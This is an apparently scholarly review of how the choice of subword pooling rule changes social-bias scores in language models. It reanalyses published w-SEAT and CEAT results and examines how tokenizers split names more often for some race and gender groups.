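"Emergent" stereotypes are stereotypes that people attach to African American women but not to African Americans or women in general. A positive score on any test means the model's associations are in the expected or stereotypical direction.

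Husse and Spitz ran each test with both w-SEAT, which uses template sentences, and CEAT, which uses Reddit comments. Eight tests on four models make 32 comparisons for each method, and each comparison has three scores, one per pooling rule. They did not measure how much the scores differed between rules, so the counts and averages below are calculated from their published scores.

The newest of these models date from 2022, and the OPT and BLOOM versions were tiny even then, so the scores can't show how large the effect is in current models. Ono and colleagues' 2026 study can't show this either, because it used only averaging.

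### How far the scores move

These five w-SEAT comparisons show the range of outcomes. The spread in the last column is the highest of the three scores minus the lowest.

| Model and test | Average | First-token | Last-token | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, career | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| GPT-2, disability | 0.77 | 0.76 | −0.73 | 1.50 |
| GPT-2, intersectional | −0.52 | 0.83 | −0.28 | 1.35 |
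| OPT, occupations | 0.88 | 0.13 | 1.23 | 1.10 |
| BLOOM, intersectional | 0.64 | 1.47 | −0.05 | 1.52 |

In GPT-2, first-token pooling gives a large stereotypical bias against African American women, while averaging gives a medium-sized bias in the opposite direction for the same names and sentences. In OPT, the measured gender bias for occupations can be almost zero or very large, depending on the pooling rule.

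The spread is at least 0.5, the usual threshold for a medium effect, in 14 of the 32 w-SEAT comparisons and 8 of the 32 CEAT ones. In 11 of the w-SEAT comparisons, one rule gives a positive score and another a negative one. Some of these reversals are trivial, such as BERT's disability scores of 0.08, −0.01 and 0.02, but in four of them one score is above 0.2 and another is below −0.2.

Across the 32 w-SEAT comparisons, first-token and last-token scores are only weakly correlated (0.34). Scores from averaging correlate at about 0.7 with each of them.

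The score from averaging falls outside the range of the first-token and last-token scores in 13 of the 32 w-SEAT comparisons, sometimes by only 0.01, although Husse and Spitz describe averaging as a compromise. On GPT-2's emergent intersectional test, first-token pooling gives 0.09, last-token pooling gives −0.54, and averaging gives −0.88. This can happen because longer vectors dominate an average, because averaging includes any middle pieces, or because the pooling rule changes the standard deviation in the denominator of $d$.

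CEAT spreads average 0.28, compared with 0.60 for w-SEAT, partly because CEAT's effect sizes are smaller to begin with. Reddit comments vary far more than templates do, which probably makes each word's association score vary more and so increases the standard deviation that effect sizes are divided by. In BLOOM, no CEAT score exceeds 0.26 under any rule, so there is little room for scores to differ between rules. All eight large CEAT spreads come from the other three models.

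### Tests with more split words move more

If pooling causes these differences, results on tests with few split words should barely change. Husse and Spitz provide a rough check, because they reduced the word lists to words in BERT's vocabulary for another experiment. The career test lost no words, while the flowers, race, illness and occupations tests each lost at least a third of theirs, and the two intersectional tests became unusable.

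| Test | Words lost in the reduction | Average w-SEAT spread | Average CEAT spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Career | None | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Race | At least a third | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Flowers | At least a third | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| Occupations | At least a third | 0.46 | 0.11 |
| Illness | At least a third | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| Emergent intersectional | No usable version left | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| Intersectional | No usable version left | 1.32 | 0.70 |

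The disability test is missing because its targets are whole phrases, so the reduction doesn't apply to it.

The pattern fits the prediction well. Measured bias changes least on the career test with both methods, and most on the two intersectional tests. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the tests also differ in length and subject. Each model also has its own tokenizer, so a word that BERT keeps whole may be split in BLOOM.

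BERT's career scores differ slightly, although they should be identical if every word is a single token. The cause could be a vocabulary mismatch rather than a coding error. The reduction used uncased BERT, but w-SEAT and CEAT used the cased version, whose vocabulary may lack one or two of the words. GPT-2's career scores differ more, at 0.12, 0.23 and 0.01, perhaps because its tokenizer can split a name at the start of a sentence even if it keeps the name whole after a space.

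The average w-SEAT spread also varies with the type of model. It is 0.75 in GPT-2, 0.69 in OPT and 0.65 in BLOOM, but 0.31 in BERT. More than half of BERT's total comes from one suspicious score on the intersectional test, and without that test its average is 0.16. A smaller spread would be expected in BERT because, unlike in a causal model, a word's first piece can draw on the pieces after it.

BERT's advantage disappears with CEAT, where its average spread is 0.30, close to GPT-2's 0.37. On the intersectional test, BERT's CEAT score is 0.54 with averaging, 0.17 with the first piece and 0.89 with the last, so bidirectional attention doesn't make the pieces interchangeable.

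First-token pooling gives the highest score on the intersectional test in all three causal models, with both w-SEAT and CEAT. Shared first tokens may contribute. "Lakisha", "Latisha" and "Latoya" all begin with "La", and the attributes "unfeminine", "unintelligent" and "unrefined" all begin with "un". If a tokenizer splits the names after "La", all three get the same first-token vector in a given template, which can raise $d$ by reducing the variation within the group. Checking this would require the individual association scores, which the paper doesn't list.

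### A score that may be a misprint

BERT's largest w-SEAT spread depends on a single number, its last-token score of 0.09 on the intersectional test. Its last-token score on the emergent intersectional test is 1.66, even though the two tests use the same 24 names and the emergent test's eight attributes per side are all among the intersectional test's 13.

Because of this overlap, each name's intersectional score is a weighted average:

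$$s_{\text{inter}} = \frac{8\,s_{\text{emergent}} + 5\,s_{\text{rest}}}{13}$$

Here $s_{\text{rest}}$ is the name's score on the five remaining attributes on each side, which include "leader" and "privileged" on one side and "athletic" and "loud" on the other. For the intersectional gap to almost vanish, the gap on these words would have to be about 8/5 times as large as the gap on the emergent words, and in the opposite direction.

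That is possible but unlikely. BERT's scores on the two tests are 1.49 and 1.38 with averaging, and 1.36 and 1.39 with the first piece. With last-token pooling, they are 0.89 and 0.87 in CEAT but differ by 1.57 in w-SEAT. Across the other 11 combinations of model and rule in w-SEAT, the two tests never differ by more than 0.74.

The preprint and the published version of Husse and Spitz's paper both give the score as 0.09, and neither marks it as significant. If the score is wrong, the error probably arose before they formatted the table. Until someone reruns the test to settle the question, the score is weak evidence that pooling matters in BERT.

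### The disability test compares phrases

The disability test produces some of the largest reversals, but it is a poor test of subword pooling. Its targets are phrases such as "a deaf person", so the rules select among whole words as well as pieces of words.

With last-token pooling, the score depends on how the phrases end. Many discouraged phrases end in "person", while most recommended ones put the person first and end in a condition or a related word, such as "schizophrenia", "illness" or "wheelchair". The test therefore largely compares the last-token vectors of "person" with those of medical words. The medical words may well be closer to negative traits, which would make the recommended phrases look worse.

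This could explain the negative last-token scores of −0.73 in GPT-2 and −0.64 in BLOOM. In a causal model, though, the last token's vector also depends on the words before it, so "a normal person" and "a lame person" still get different vectors for "person".

It is unclear whether the code for first-token pooling used the vector for the article at the start of each phrase. If it did, a causal model would give the same score in any one template to the 41 of 46 phrases that begin with "a". The other five are all discouraged phrases.

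This puts a ceiling on the effect size. The most extreme result occurs when those five phrases all have the same score, a distance $\delta$ from everyone else's. The gap between the lists is then $5\delta/23$, and $\delta$ cancels when it is divided by the standard deviation:

$$|d|_{\max} = \frac{5/23}{\sqrt{\dfrac{5}{46}\cdot\dfrac{41}{46}}} \approx 0.70$$

Variation between templates can only lower this ceiling. BLOOM's first-token score of 0.59 is below it, but GPT-2's 0.76 and OPT's 0.79 are above it. So in at least those two models, the code can't have used the article for every phrase in the same set of templates. It may have handled some phrases differently, or the templates may have varied between phrases. Either way, the printed word lists and the stated rule don't fully determine what the score measures.

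Without the disability test and BERT's doubtful intersectional comparison, 10 of the remaining 27 comparisons have large w-SEAT spreads, down from 14 in the full set. The disagreement between pooling rules therefore doesn't depend on those results.

### What supports the original conclusion

No rule consistently finds the most bias. Averaged over all 32 w-SEAT comparisons, the effect size is 0.51 with averaging, 0.59 with the first piece and 0.34 with the last. The broad ordering of the models is also stable:

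| Model | Average | First-token | Last-token |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| OPT | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| BLOOM | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| GPT-2 | 0.09 | 0.39 | −0.13 |

BERT and OPT score well above BLOOM and GPT-2 under every pooling rule, so someone looking at overall patterns could reasonably conclude that pooling matters little. Husse and Spitz may have had overall patterns in mind when they briefly discussed pooling, in a passage mainly about whether to use word or sentence vectors.

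The number of significant results is similar under the three pooling rules, but they are not always the same results. At a p-value below 0.01, the threshold Husse and Spitz use for printing scores in bold, 20 of the 32 w-SEAT scores are significant with averaging, 20 with the first piece and 17 with the last. Significance depends on the rule in 12 of the 32 comparisons. For example, GPT-2's occupations score is significant only with the last piece, and its intersectional score only with the first.

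These totals also hide reversals in the direction of bias. The permutation test detects only effects in the stereotypical direction, so no negative w-SEAT score is in bold, however large. GPT-2's disability score of −0.73 therefore counts as non-significant, as a score of zero would. A two-sided test might well have found two significant effects in opposite directions.

The p-values are also too low. BLOOM's last-token score on the flowers test is only 0.18, yet it is in bold as significant. With 25 flowers and 25 insects, an effect that small would easily arise by chance. It can reach significance only if the test counts each word in each template as a separate item, giving hundreds of items per list. But "rose" in one template and "rose" in another are not independent evidence about flowers.

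A more cautious measure of uncertainty treats the word as the unit. With $n$ words in each target list, the standard error of a small effect size is roughly

$$\text{SE}(d) \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

This gives 0.50 for the career test's eight names, 0.41 for the 12 names in the intersectional tests and 0.28 for 25 flowers, so choosing 12 different but equally suitable names could easily move the score by 0.4. The best argument for the original conclusion is that a shift of 0.2 or 0.3 from pooling is no larger than the uncertainty from the choice of names.

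The larger shifts are harder to dismiss, since 12 of the 14 w-SEAT spreads of at least 0.5 are more than twice the standard error. The two exceptions are GPT-2 and OPT on the illness test, which has only six words per list. The three w-SEAT scores for a model use the same names and sentences, so sampling can't explain why they differ. It only makes it uncertain whether new names would show the same difference.

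### Pooling compared with other choices

Husse and Spitz argue that other decisions also have a substantial effect on bias scores, such as whether the context comes from templates or Reddit comments, and whether a group is represented by names ("Kate") or group terms ("woman"). Their tables let us compare these choices with pooling. The figures below are average absolute changes in effect size across the four models. For pooling, we use the average difference between any two rules, because the spread over all three would exaggerate the effect of a single switch.

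| Choice | Average change in w-SEAT | Average change in CEAT |
|---|---|---|
| One pooling rule or another | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Templates or Reddit comments | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Names or group terms | 0.48 | 0.23 |

In w-SEAT, pooling changes measured bias about as much as context does, and somewhat less than the choice between names and terms. Leaving out the disability test and BERT's doubtful comparison lowers the pooling figure to 0.35 and the context figure to 0.38. Calling the effect of context substantial and the effect of pooling absent would therefore be inconsistent. In CEAT, however, pooling has only half as much effect as context, which gives the original conclusion more support.

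The comparison between names and terms covers six tests instead of eight, since the flowers and disability tests have only one version. It also doesn't isolate the effect of wording, because the group terms for race are phrases such as "Nigerian American", which raise the same problem of pooling over several words.

The three pooling rules are meant to be different ways of reading the same word in the same sentence, so a change in the score is more clearly a measurement fault when it comes from pooling than when it comes from these other choices. Reddit comments and templates are different texts, and a model might really have different associations in them. Names and group terms also have different meanings.

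### Pooling and failed replications

Husse and Spitz attributed most differences from earlier CEAT results to random sampling of Reddit comments. The exception was the reversed sign on GPT-2's two intersectional tests, which they attributed to the original study shortening "fried-chicken" to "chicken". Their results for each pooling rule suggest that pooling was a larger cause.

The original CEAT scores can also help show whether Guo and Caliskan used the last piece, as they wrote, or the first, as Husse and Spitz stated:

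| Model and test | Original score | Last-token | Average | First-token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, intersectional | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.17 |
| BERT, emergent intersectional | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2, intersectional | −0.19 | 0.00 | 0.48 | 1.17 |
| GPT-2, emergent intersectional | −0.14 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.83 |

The last-token scores are closest to the originals in all four rows. Across the six tests that appear in both studies, the average difference from the original BERT scores is 0.09 with last-token pooling, 0.26 with averaging and 0.41 with first-token pooling. For GPT-2, the differences are 0.15, 0.31 and 0.56. This is good independent evidence that Guo and Caliskan used the pooling rule they reported.

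Pooling also changes the explanation for the reversed signs. On GPT-2's intersectional test, the original and the replication with average pooling differ by 0.67. Switching the replication to last-token pooling reduces the difference to 0.19. On the emergent test, the same switch reduces it from 0.44 to 0.14. Pooling therefore accounts for roughly 70% of each difference.

The explanation about "fried-chicken" may still be partly right, because the two causes overlap. Last-token pooling discards "fried" and keeps the end of "chicken", so it largely removes the difference between the word lists. But "fried-chicken" is only one of 13 attributes on its side of the intersectional test and one of eight on the emergent test, so it would need an unusually large effect to move the scores this far alone. Testing both versions of the word under all three pooling rules would separate the causes.

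On the career test, Guo and Caliskan got 0.34 from GPT-2, while the later scores are 0.03, 0.02 and 0.03 under the three pooling rules. Some difference between the studies other than pooling must be responsible for this gap.

The w-SEAT replications are less informative. For the five tests that both studies ran on BERT, all three rules come within about 0.1 of Tan and Celis's scores on average, so we can't tell from the comparison which rule they used. For GPT-2, first-token pooling comes closest, but the average difference is still 0.50. On the flowers test, Tan and Celis got −0.11, while the later scores range from 0.47 to 0.74. Husse and Spitz suggest that different templates or model versions caused the mismatch, and the pooling rule doesn't explain it any better.

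### Published findings that depend on the rule

Two of Guo and Caliskan's main conclusions depend on the pooling rule. One is that intersectional biases were the strongest in every model they studied. In the later CEAT scores for BERT, this holds when the last piece represents the word, with the two intersectional tests scoring 0.89 and 0.87 and no other test exceeding 0.61. With averaging, the flowers test scores highest at 0.72, and the intersectional tests score 0.54 and 0.51. With the first piece, the intersectional tests score 0.17 and 0.13, the lowest of the eight tests.

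They also found less bias in GPT-2 than in BERT. Averaged over the eight tests that Husse and Spitz ran, the CEAT scores agree under two of the rules:

| Model | Last-token | Average | First-token |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| GPT-2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.34 |

With last-token pooling, GPT-2 appears almost unbiased and BERT clearly biased. With first-token pooling, GPT-2 scores slightly higher. The two intersectional tests account for most of this change. Guo and Caliskan had a good reason to use the last piece in a causal model, so the first-token result doesn't refute their findings. But last-token scores come from the same top layer, where a few dominant components can hide associations in GPT-2, so a score near zero isn't good evidence that the model has little bias.

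## Are some groups' names split more often, and does that distort the comparison?

Bias scores change most with the pooling rule in tests that compare white men's names with Black women's names. Tokenizers also split Black women's names far more often. BERT's tokenizer keeps 62% of white men's names whole, but only 8% of Black women's. A difference in the two groups' bias scores could therefore come from a stereotype the model has learned, the rarity of one group's names in its training text, or the splitting itself. No study has fully separated these causes.

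### How often tokenizers split each group's names

Wolfe and Caliskan (2021), in *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, studied 3,757 US first names in BERT, GPT-2, XLNet and T5. The names came from mortgage records in which applicants reported their race. They labeled each name with the race that applicants with that name reported most often, and with the gender of most babies given that name in 1990. The table shows what share of each group's names are single tokens.

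| Group | Names | BERT | GPT-2 | T5 | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White male | 1,216 | 61.9% | 53.5% | 32.8% | 59.0% |
| Black male | 32 | 56.3% | 43.8% | 21.9% | 53.1% |
| Asian male | 263 | 33.1% | 37.6% | 19.8% | 39.2% |
| Hispanic male | 243 | 32.9% | 24.3% | 11.9% | 33.7% |
| White female | 1,621 | 30.8% | 21.1% | 12.2% | 26.2% |
| Asian female | 156 | 21.8% | 25.0% | 19.9% | 30.8% |
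| Hispanic female | 189 | 12.2% | 8.5% | 7.4% | 7.9% |
| Black female | 37 | 8.1% | 54.1% | 2.7% | 16.2% |

Most of this pattern follows from frequency. In BERT, the Spearman correlation between a name's frequency in the training text and whether it is a single token is .835. In the other models it ranges from .630 to .792. In the copy of Wikipedia used for the counts, the median white male name appears 28,455 times and the median Black female name 1,566 times.

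The 54.1% for Black women's names in GPT-2 (20 of only 37 names) is hard to explain. It is the highest figure in its column, although Wolfe and Caliskan write that every model keeps white men's names whole most often. In a reconstruction of GPT-2's training text, the median Black female name is half as frequent as the median white female name, yet only 21.1% of white women's names are single tokens. An and Rudinger (2023), in *Nichelle and Nancy*, started from a larger list and found only 12 Black women's names that GPT-2's tokenizer keeps whole. They used different criteria for including names, so 20 is not impossible, but someone should check the figure before relying on it.

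The finding that BERT splits Black and white men's names at nearly the same rate also rests on a short list of 32 Black men's names. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) found a much larger gap using Florida voter registrations and 12 tokenizers, including GPT-5's. Its main comparison covers 7,469 fairly common names that are clearly associated with one race and one gender.

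| Group | Names | Single token in at least one tokenizer | Single token in all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White male | 1,433 | 64.8% | 14.9% |
| Asian male | 286 | 57.3% | 10.8% |
| Hispanic male | 637 | 37.5% | 3.6% |
| Asian female | 289 | 35.6% | 6.9% |
| White female | 2,100 | 35.1% | 5.0% |
| Black male | 648 | 25.2% | 2.9% |
| Hispanic female | 1,197 | 16.7% | 2.5% |
| Black female | 879 | 12.1% | 1.4% |

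Current tokenizers still split some groups' names far more often than others'. After adjusting for how common and how long the names are, the odds that a Black name is a single token in at least one tokenizer are 0.42 times those for a white name, and the odds for a man's name are 3.36 times those for a woman's name. But Nayeem and Rafiei measured how common a name is by how many people have it, not by how often it appears in training text. If people write about men more than women, a man's name can appear in a tokenizer's training text more often than an equally common woman's name.

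### Does rarity make names look unpleasant?

Wolfe and Caliskan also tested whether rare names get worse bias scores. They put each name at the end of "This person's name is", averaged the vectors of the name's pieces, and computed the one-word effect size that they later used in VAST. For each model they chose the layer that best matched human ratings of pleasantness (layer 9 in BERT). They correlated the scores with the names' frequency, using non-white names for the pleasantness tests and women's names for the career test.

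| Score correlated with frequency | BERT | GPT-2 | T5 | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasantness, 25 attribute words per set | .492 | −.011 | .020 | −.139 |
| Pleasantness, 8 attribute words per set | −.021 | −.022 | .229 | .020 |
| Career rather than family | −.553 | .065 | .063 | −.333 |

The .492 correlation for BERT disappears with the shorter lists, which are supposed to measure the same thing. So although it looks like strong evidence that BERT associates rarer minority names less with pleasantness, it can't be a general fact about how BERT represents these names.

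Splitting is one possible explanation. If BERT splits more of the 25 unpleasant words than of the 25 pleasant ones, the imbalance effect derived earlier could make rare names look unpleasant. Wolfe and Caliskan don't report how the attribute words split, so this is a guess. The inflation factor for the names can't be the cause, because it cancels when the one-word effect size divides each name's score by the spread of that name's cosines.

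The reported p-value of 10⁻¹⁶⁷ also doesn't match the number of names. A correlation of .492 among the list's 920 non-white names gives a p-value of about 10⁻⁵⁷, and reaching the published value would take roughly three times as many names. The calculation may have included white names, in which case the correlation reflects race as well as frequency.

The career result is in the opposite direction. In BERT, common women's names are more strongly associated with family than rare ones are, so rarity goes with a weaker gender stereotype. BERT may have learned less about the rare names, or averaging their pieces may blur what it has learned, and the correlation is consistent with both explanations.

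### Split names vary less between sentences

To see how much a name's vector depends on its context, Wolfe and Caliskan collected 1,000 Reddit comments containing "Taylor" and substituted every other name in turn. A name's self-similarity is the average cosine between its $n$ = 1,000 vectors:

$$\text{self-similarity}(w) = \frac{1}{n^2-n}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i}\cos(w_i,w_j)$$

Split names had higher self-similarity in every model and at every reported layer. In BERT's layer 9, the averages were .840 for split names and .772 for single-token names. In GPT-2's top layer, they were .974 and .810.

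Wolfe and Caliskan computed these figures by joining the pieces' vectors end to end rather than averaging them, so a two-piece name in BERT had 1,536 numbers instead of 768. This works for comparing a name with itself, but an association test needs vectors of equal length. It is an open question whether averaged vectors also vary less between sentences.

They interpreted the result as overfitting, meaning the model had tied rare names too closely to the few contexts it had seen them in. This interpretation depended on a second finding, that rare names' vectors also move further from their input vectors as they pass through the layers. Wolfe (2022) withdrew that finding in *Erratum to 2021.emnlp-main.41* because the code had transposed a matrix by mistake. After the correction, there was no significant correlation with frequency. The erratum doesn't mention the self-similarity results, but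 without the second finding they are weak evidence of overfitting. A simpler explanation is that each piece of a split name has other pieces of the same name next to it, so part of its context stays the same in all 1,000 sentences.

### Why the three causes are hard to separate

A name's frequency affects both how much the model learns about it and whether the tokenizer splits it, and frequency itself differs between groups. A simple model shows what this does to a bias test. Suppose a name's association score has a part $\beta_G$ that depends on group $X$'s stereotype relative to $Y$'s, a part that rises by $\beta_f$ for each unit of log frequency, and a part $\beta_T$ that applies only if the name is split. The difference between the two groups' average scores is then

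$$\bar s_X-\bar s_Y = \beta_G + \beta_f\left(\overline{\log f}_X-\overline{\log f}_Y\right) + \beta_T\,(p_X-p_Y)$$

where $p_X$ and $p_Y$ are the split rates. WEAT measures only the total on the left. With BERT's split rates for white men's and Black women's names, 38.1% and 91.9%, a drop of just 0.02 in the score of every split name would add 0.011 to the gap.

A researcher could try to estimate the three parts with a regression, but that requires both split and single-token names in each group at similar frequencies. Only three of the 37 Black women's names in the 2021 list are single tokens in BERT.

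Rarity can distort a bias score even without splitting. Valentini and Fernandez Slezak (2023), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, studied GloVe and a version of word2vec, which give every word one vector. Both tended to associate frequent words with men. This dependence persisted when they randomly shuffled the words in the training text, which destroys real associations but leaves frequencies unchanged, so part of the measured gender bias was an artefact of frequency.

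Splitting can also have an effect apart from that of frequency. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, isolated this effect by comparing the last subwords added to a tokenizer's vocabulary before it reached its preset size with the first ones left out. The two groups have similar frequencies, but only the added subwords are single tokens. Having its own vocabulary entry made a string about 2.7 times as probable in models with 850 million parameters, and about 17 times as probable in some smaller models.

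That experiment measured how well models predict text, not social bias. The same comparison would work for association scores if enough names fell near the cutoff.

### Separating group from token count

An and Rudinger tested whether token count matters among names from the same group. They chose up to 30 names for each combination of race, gender and token count (one, two or three in BERT), 686 in all. They put the names into multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations, where the right answer shouldn't depend on the name. For each name, they measured how often a version of BERT trained on such questions chose wrong answers containing a particular word. With "Nichelle" in the question, the model chose 183 of the 5,457 wrong answers containing "violent", or 3.4%. They repeated this for 736 words, which gave each name a profile of 736 rates.

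One test compared two groups of names by averaging three random profiles from each and assigning every name to the group with the nearer average. The assignments would be right about half the time if the model treated the groups alike, but for most pairs of groups in BERT, they were right nearly every time. The test perfectly separated Black women's names from white women's names when all the names were single tokens, so splitting can't account for all of the difference between those groups. It also separated Black women's names with one token from those with three, so race and gender can't account for all the differences between names either. The results for RoBERTa and GPT-2 were similar but weaker.

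The pooling rule can't have caused these differences, because the model answered the questions directly and nobody extracted word vectors. Retraining BERT on questions with names balanced across groups and token counts barely reduced them, which suggests that the differences mostly arose in its original training.

But single-token names are also more common, and An and Rudinger didn't hold frequency fixed, so the apparent effect of token count could be partly an effect of rarity. Their measure also detects consistent differences, however small, and doesn't show which group those differences favor.

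### Evidence from newer models

Nayeem and Rafiei accounted for frequency by matching names. Each of their 200 pairs contains one name that is a single token in Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-3-3B, and one that is split into two or three. The two names belong to the same race and gender group and are similar in length and in how many people have them. The researchers used half the pairs to design the measurement and the other half to test it.

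The researchers gave each model a short description of, for example, a fellowship applicant, followed by "In one adjective, [name] seems". At a middle layer, they read the probabilities of adjectives such as "excellent" and "weak" and weighted each by how favorable it is, on a scale from −5 to 5. For the fellowship, single-token names scored 0.131 higher on average than names split into several tokens. Nearly all of this difference came from Qwen, where the gap was 0.366, compared with 0.026 in Llama and 0.001 in Ministral.

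The gap also changed before it reached the models' output, where the fellowship gap was −0.027, not distinguishable from zero, and the job application gap was −0.100, in favor of the split names. Something associated with splitting clearly affects Qwen's internal calculations, but these results don't show a consistent disadvantage in what the models would write. They also don't prove that splitting is the cause, because Nayeem and Rafiei couldn't observe how often each name appeared in the models' training text.

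Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, found no sign that a name's token count affects whether models prefer it. They asked small models which of two names fitted a sentence better and collected 300,000 answers. Gender, age, popularity and race affected the choice, but the preferred names had about as many tokens as the others. The evidence is limited because all the names were among the 500 most popular for their gender and decade, which leaves out many of the names that tokenizers split most.

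Another approach is to give a model the same name split in different ways, which holds the name, its associations and its frequency fixed. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and Ahia, 2025) did this with ordinary text and found that models, especially stronger ones, could often handle splits they had never seen in training. But the models treated the unusual splits as misspellings. Splitting "Nancy" in a model that normally keeps it whole would therefore measure the effect of an unfamiliar spelling, whereas a model that always splits "Nichelle" was trained on its pieces.

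Training small models from scratch would avoid this problem. Researchers could train two models on the same text, one with every test name in its vocabulary and one with none, and run the same bias test on both. Any systematic difference would come from splitting. Training more pairs on shuffled text would show how much of the remaining score is due to frequency. None of the studies above did this for names.

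### Measurement error or a real disadvantage?

Score differences caused by splitting names can be read as errors. A bias test is meant to measure what a model associates with a group, and if "Latisha" would get a different score as a single token, the difference does not reflect a stereotype about Black women. The shuffled-text result supports this reading because it shows that a bias score can depend on a word's frequency even when there are no associations to find.

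On this reading, the best pooling rule brings a split name's vector closest to the vector it would have had as a single token. Averaging is a reasonable candidate in BERT, where it does best on word similarity, although it also introduces the inflation effect. Using only single-token names would remove the problem but leave just three Black women's names, which is too few for a test. Those three are also probably unusual, since names that appear often enough in books and Wikipedia to get their own tokens may have different associations from the rest.

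The other reading is that splitting is part of how the model treats people. Someone called Nichelle can't control how the model splits her name, so if splitting makes the model worse at handling it, correcting the bias measurement for splitting would hide a real problem. An and Rudinger's results support this reading, because the differences appeared in the model's answers.

Uneven splitting isn't limited to names. According to *Tokenization Matters*, tokenizers break up pronouns such as "xe" and "zir" much more than "he" and "she", which contributes to models misgendering people. One proposed remedy is to make the tokenizer treat all these pronouns alike. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) reports that current tokenizers, including those of GPT-5 and Llama 3, use an average of 0.07 more tokens per word for African American English than for standard American English. Indian and Singaporean English,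 however, take fewer tokens than the standard.

If the aim is to measure this disadvantage, split names have to stay in the test, and the pooling rule should reflect the information the rest of the model uses. No rule does this exactly, because later tokens can attend to every piece of a name. In a causal model, the last piece at a middle layer probably comes closest, since it often represents the whole name. Averaging suits studies of systems that average BERT's vectors, as some search systems do. First-token pooling in a causal model ignores the rest of the name, so it is hard to defend for either aim.

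Both readings can be right about different parts of the same score. If a difference appears under one pooling rule and vanishes under another, it depends on how the researcher combined the token vectors and is weak evidence of how the model treats anyone. The reversals in GPT-2's intersectional scores are an example. A difference in the model's own answers is real whatever its cause, though it may arise because the names are rare rather than because they are split.

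A study that only averages the pieces' vectors can't make this distinction. Wolfe and Caliskan's .492 might remain if the last piece were used instead, or it might disappear, as it did with the shorter word lists. The same uncertainty applies to Ono and colleagues' tests of European American and African American names. Even if all three rules gave the same result, splitting could still have an effect, because it could shift the vectors of all of a name's pieces in the same direction.

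## How can a study avoid or expose dependence on the pooling rule?

The most practical safeguard is to compute the bias score with all three pooling rules and publish all three results. A researcher can also avoid pooling by keeping only single-token words, using sentence vectors, replacing vectors with probabilities, or testing a model that never splits words. But each of these alternatives changes something else about the test, and that change sometimes affects the score more than the choice of pooling rule does.

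### Keeping only single-token words

A study that uses only single-token words doesn't depend on the pooling rule, but it has to drop many words. Husse and Spitz kept only words in BERT's vocabulary, which removed at least a third of the words from four tests and emptied the two intersectional ones. The Black women's names are probably why those two were emptied, since BERT's vocabulary almost certainly includes names like "Andrew" and "Jack".

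In *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, Kurita and colleagues removed target words that BERT's vocabulary lacked, then dropped random words from the longer list until both lists were the same length. Only five African American names were left. They also tested the shortened lists on GloVe, which never splits words. The effect size was 1.01, which is large by the usual standard, but the effect was significant at the 0.01 level only with the full lists. The GloVe vectors hadn't changed, so shortening the lists was enough to lose significance.

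The standard error of a small effect size is about 0.63 with five names on each side and 0.25 with 32 on each side. There are 252 ways to divide ten names into two labelled groups of five. If ties count toward $p$, the real division must rank first or second among them for $p$ to fall below 0.01.

Dropping words can also change the score. This table gives Husse and Spitz's CEAT scores for BERT with averaging, before and after the reduction. The last column shows how far apart the three pooling rules' scores are on the full lists.

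| Test | Full lists | Words in BERT's vocabulary | Change | Spread across pooling rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Race | 0.20 | −0.17 | −0.37 | 0.07 |
| Career | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Illness | 0.02 | −0.42 | −0.44 | 0.55 |
| Occupations | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

On the race test, using reduced word lists to avoid the pooling choice changed the score five times as much as changing the pooling rule could. Husse and Spitz call the reduced lists a reasonable approximation of the full ones, citing the flowers test as an example. That description is fair for flowers and occupations, but not for race, where the score changes sign, or illness, where a score near zero becomes clearly negative.

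These changes don't show that splitting distorted the original scores. The shorter lists contain different, more common words, and their scores are more affected by chance. If the race test kept only about five names per side, as in Kurita and colleagues' version, chance could easily explain the difference between 0.20 and −0.17. Some remaining words may also still be split, because the uncased and cased vocabularies differ.

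As a compromise, a study can remove split words from the attribute lists only and keep all the names. Most pleasant and unpleasant words are common, and VAST kept 23 of the 25 on each side after removing the split ones. This eliminates the artefact that requires unequal splitting in both the names and the attribute words. The researcher still needs a pooling rule for the names, and averaging can still inflate their scores. The compromise also works badly for the intersectional tests, whose attributes include rare strings such as "bigbutt" and "darkskinned".

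Garí Soler and colleagues suggest subtracting a constant from the cosines of split pairs to shift them into the range of unsplit pairs. This correction keeps every word. They note that the best constant may depend on the application. For a bias test, the constant should come from neutral words outside the test, because one estimated from the test words could also remove some of the bias. They did not try the correction on association tests.

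### Using sentence vectors

Sentence vectors need no pooling rule, but the rest of the sentence can hide the word of interest. Husse and Spitz tried them both in template sentences and in CEAT, with these results:

| Model and test | Context | Sentence vector | Averaged word vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, intersectional | Templates | −0.53 | 1.49 |
| GPT-2, race | Templates | 0.38 | 1.24 |
| BERT, flowers | Reddit (CEAT) | 0.31 | 0.72 |
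| OPT, flowers | Reddit (CEAT) | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| OPT, emergent intersectional | Reddit (CEAT) | 0.04 | 0.81 |

When CEAT uses sentence vectors, all 24 of its scores for GPT-2, OPT and BLOOM lie between −0.02 and 0.13. The method is probably insensitive, but someone who used only this method would conclude that the three models have almost no bias. The sentence vector in these models is the vector of the last token, and a name several words earlier may have little influence on it. OPT's flowers score also falls in this narrow range, even though a preference for flowers over insects is about the safest expectation in any of these tests.

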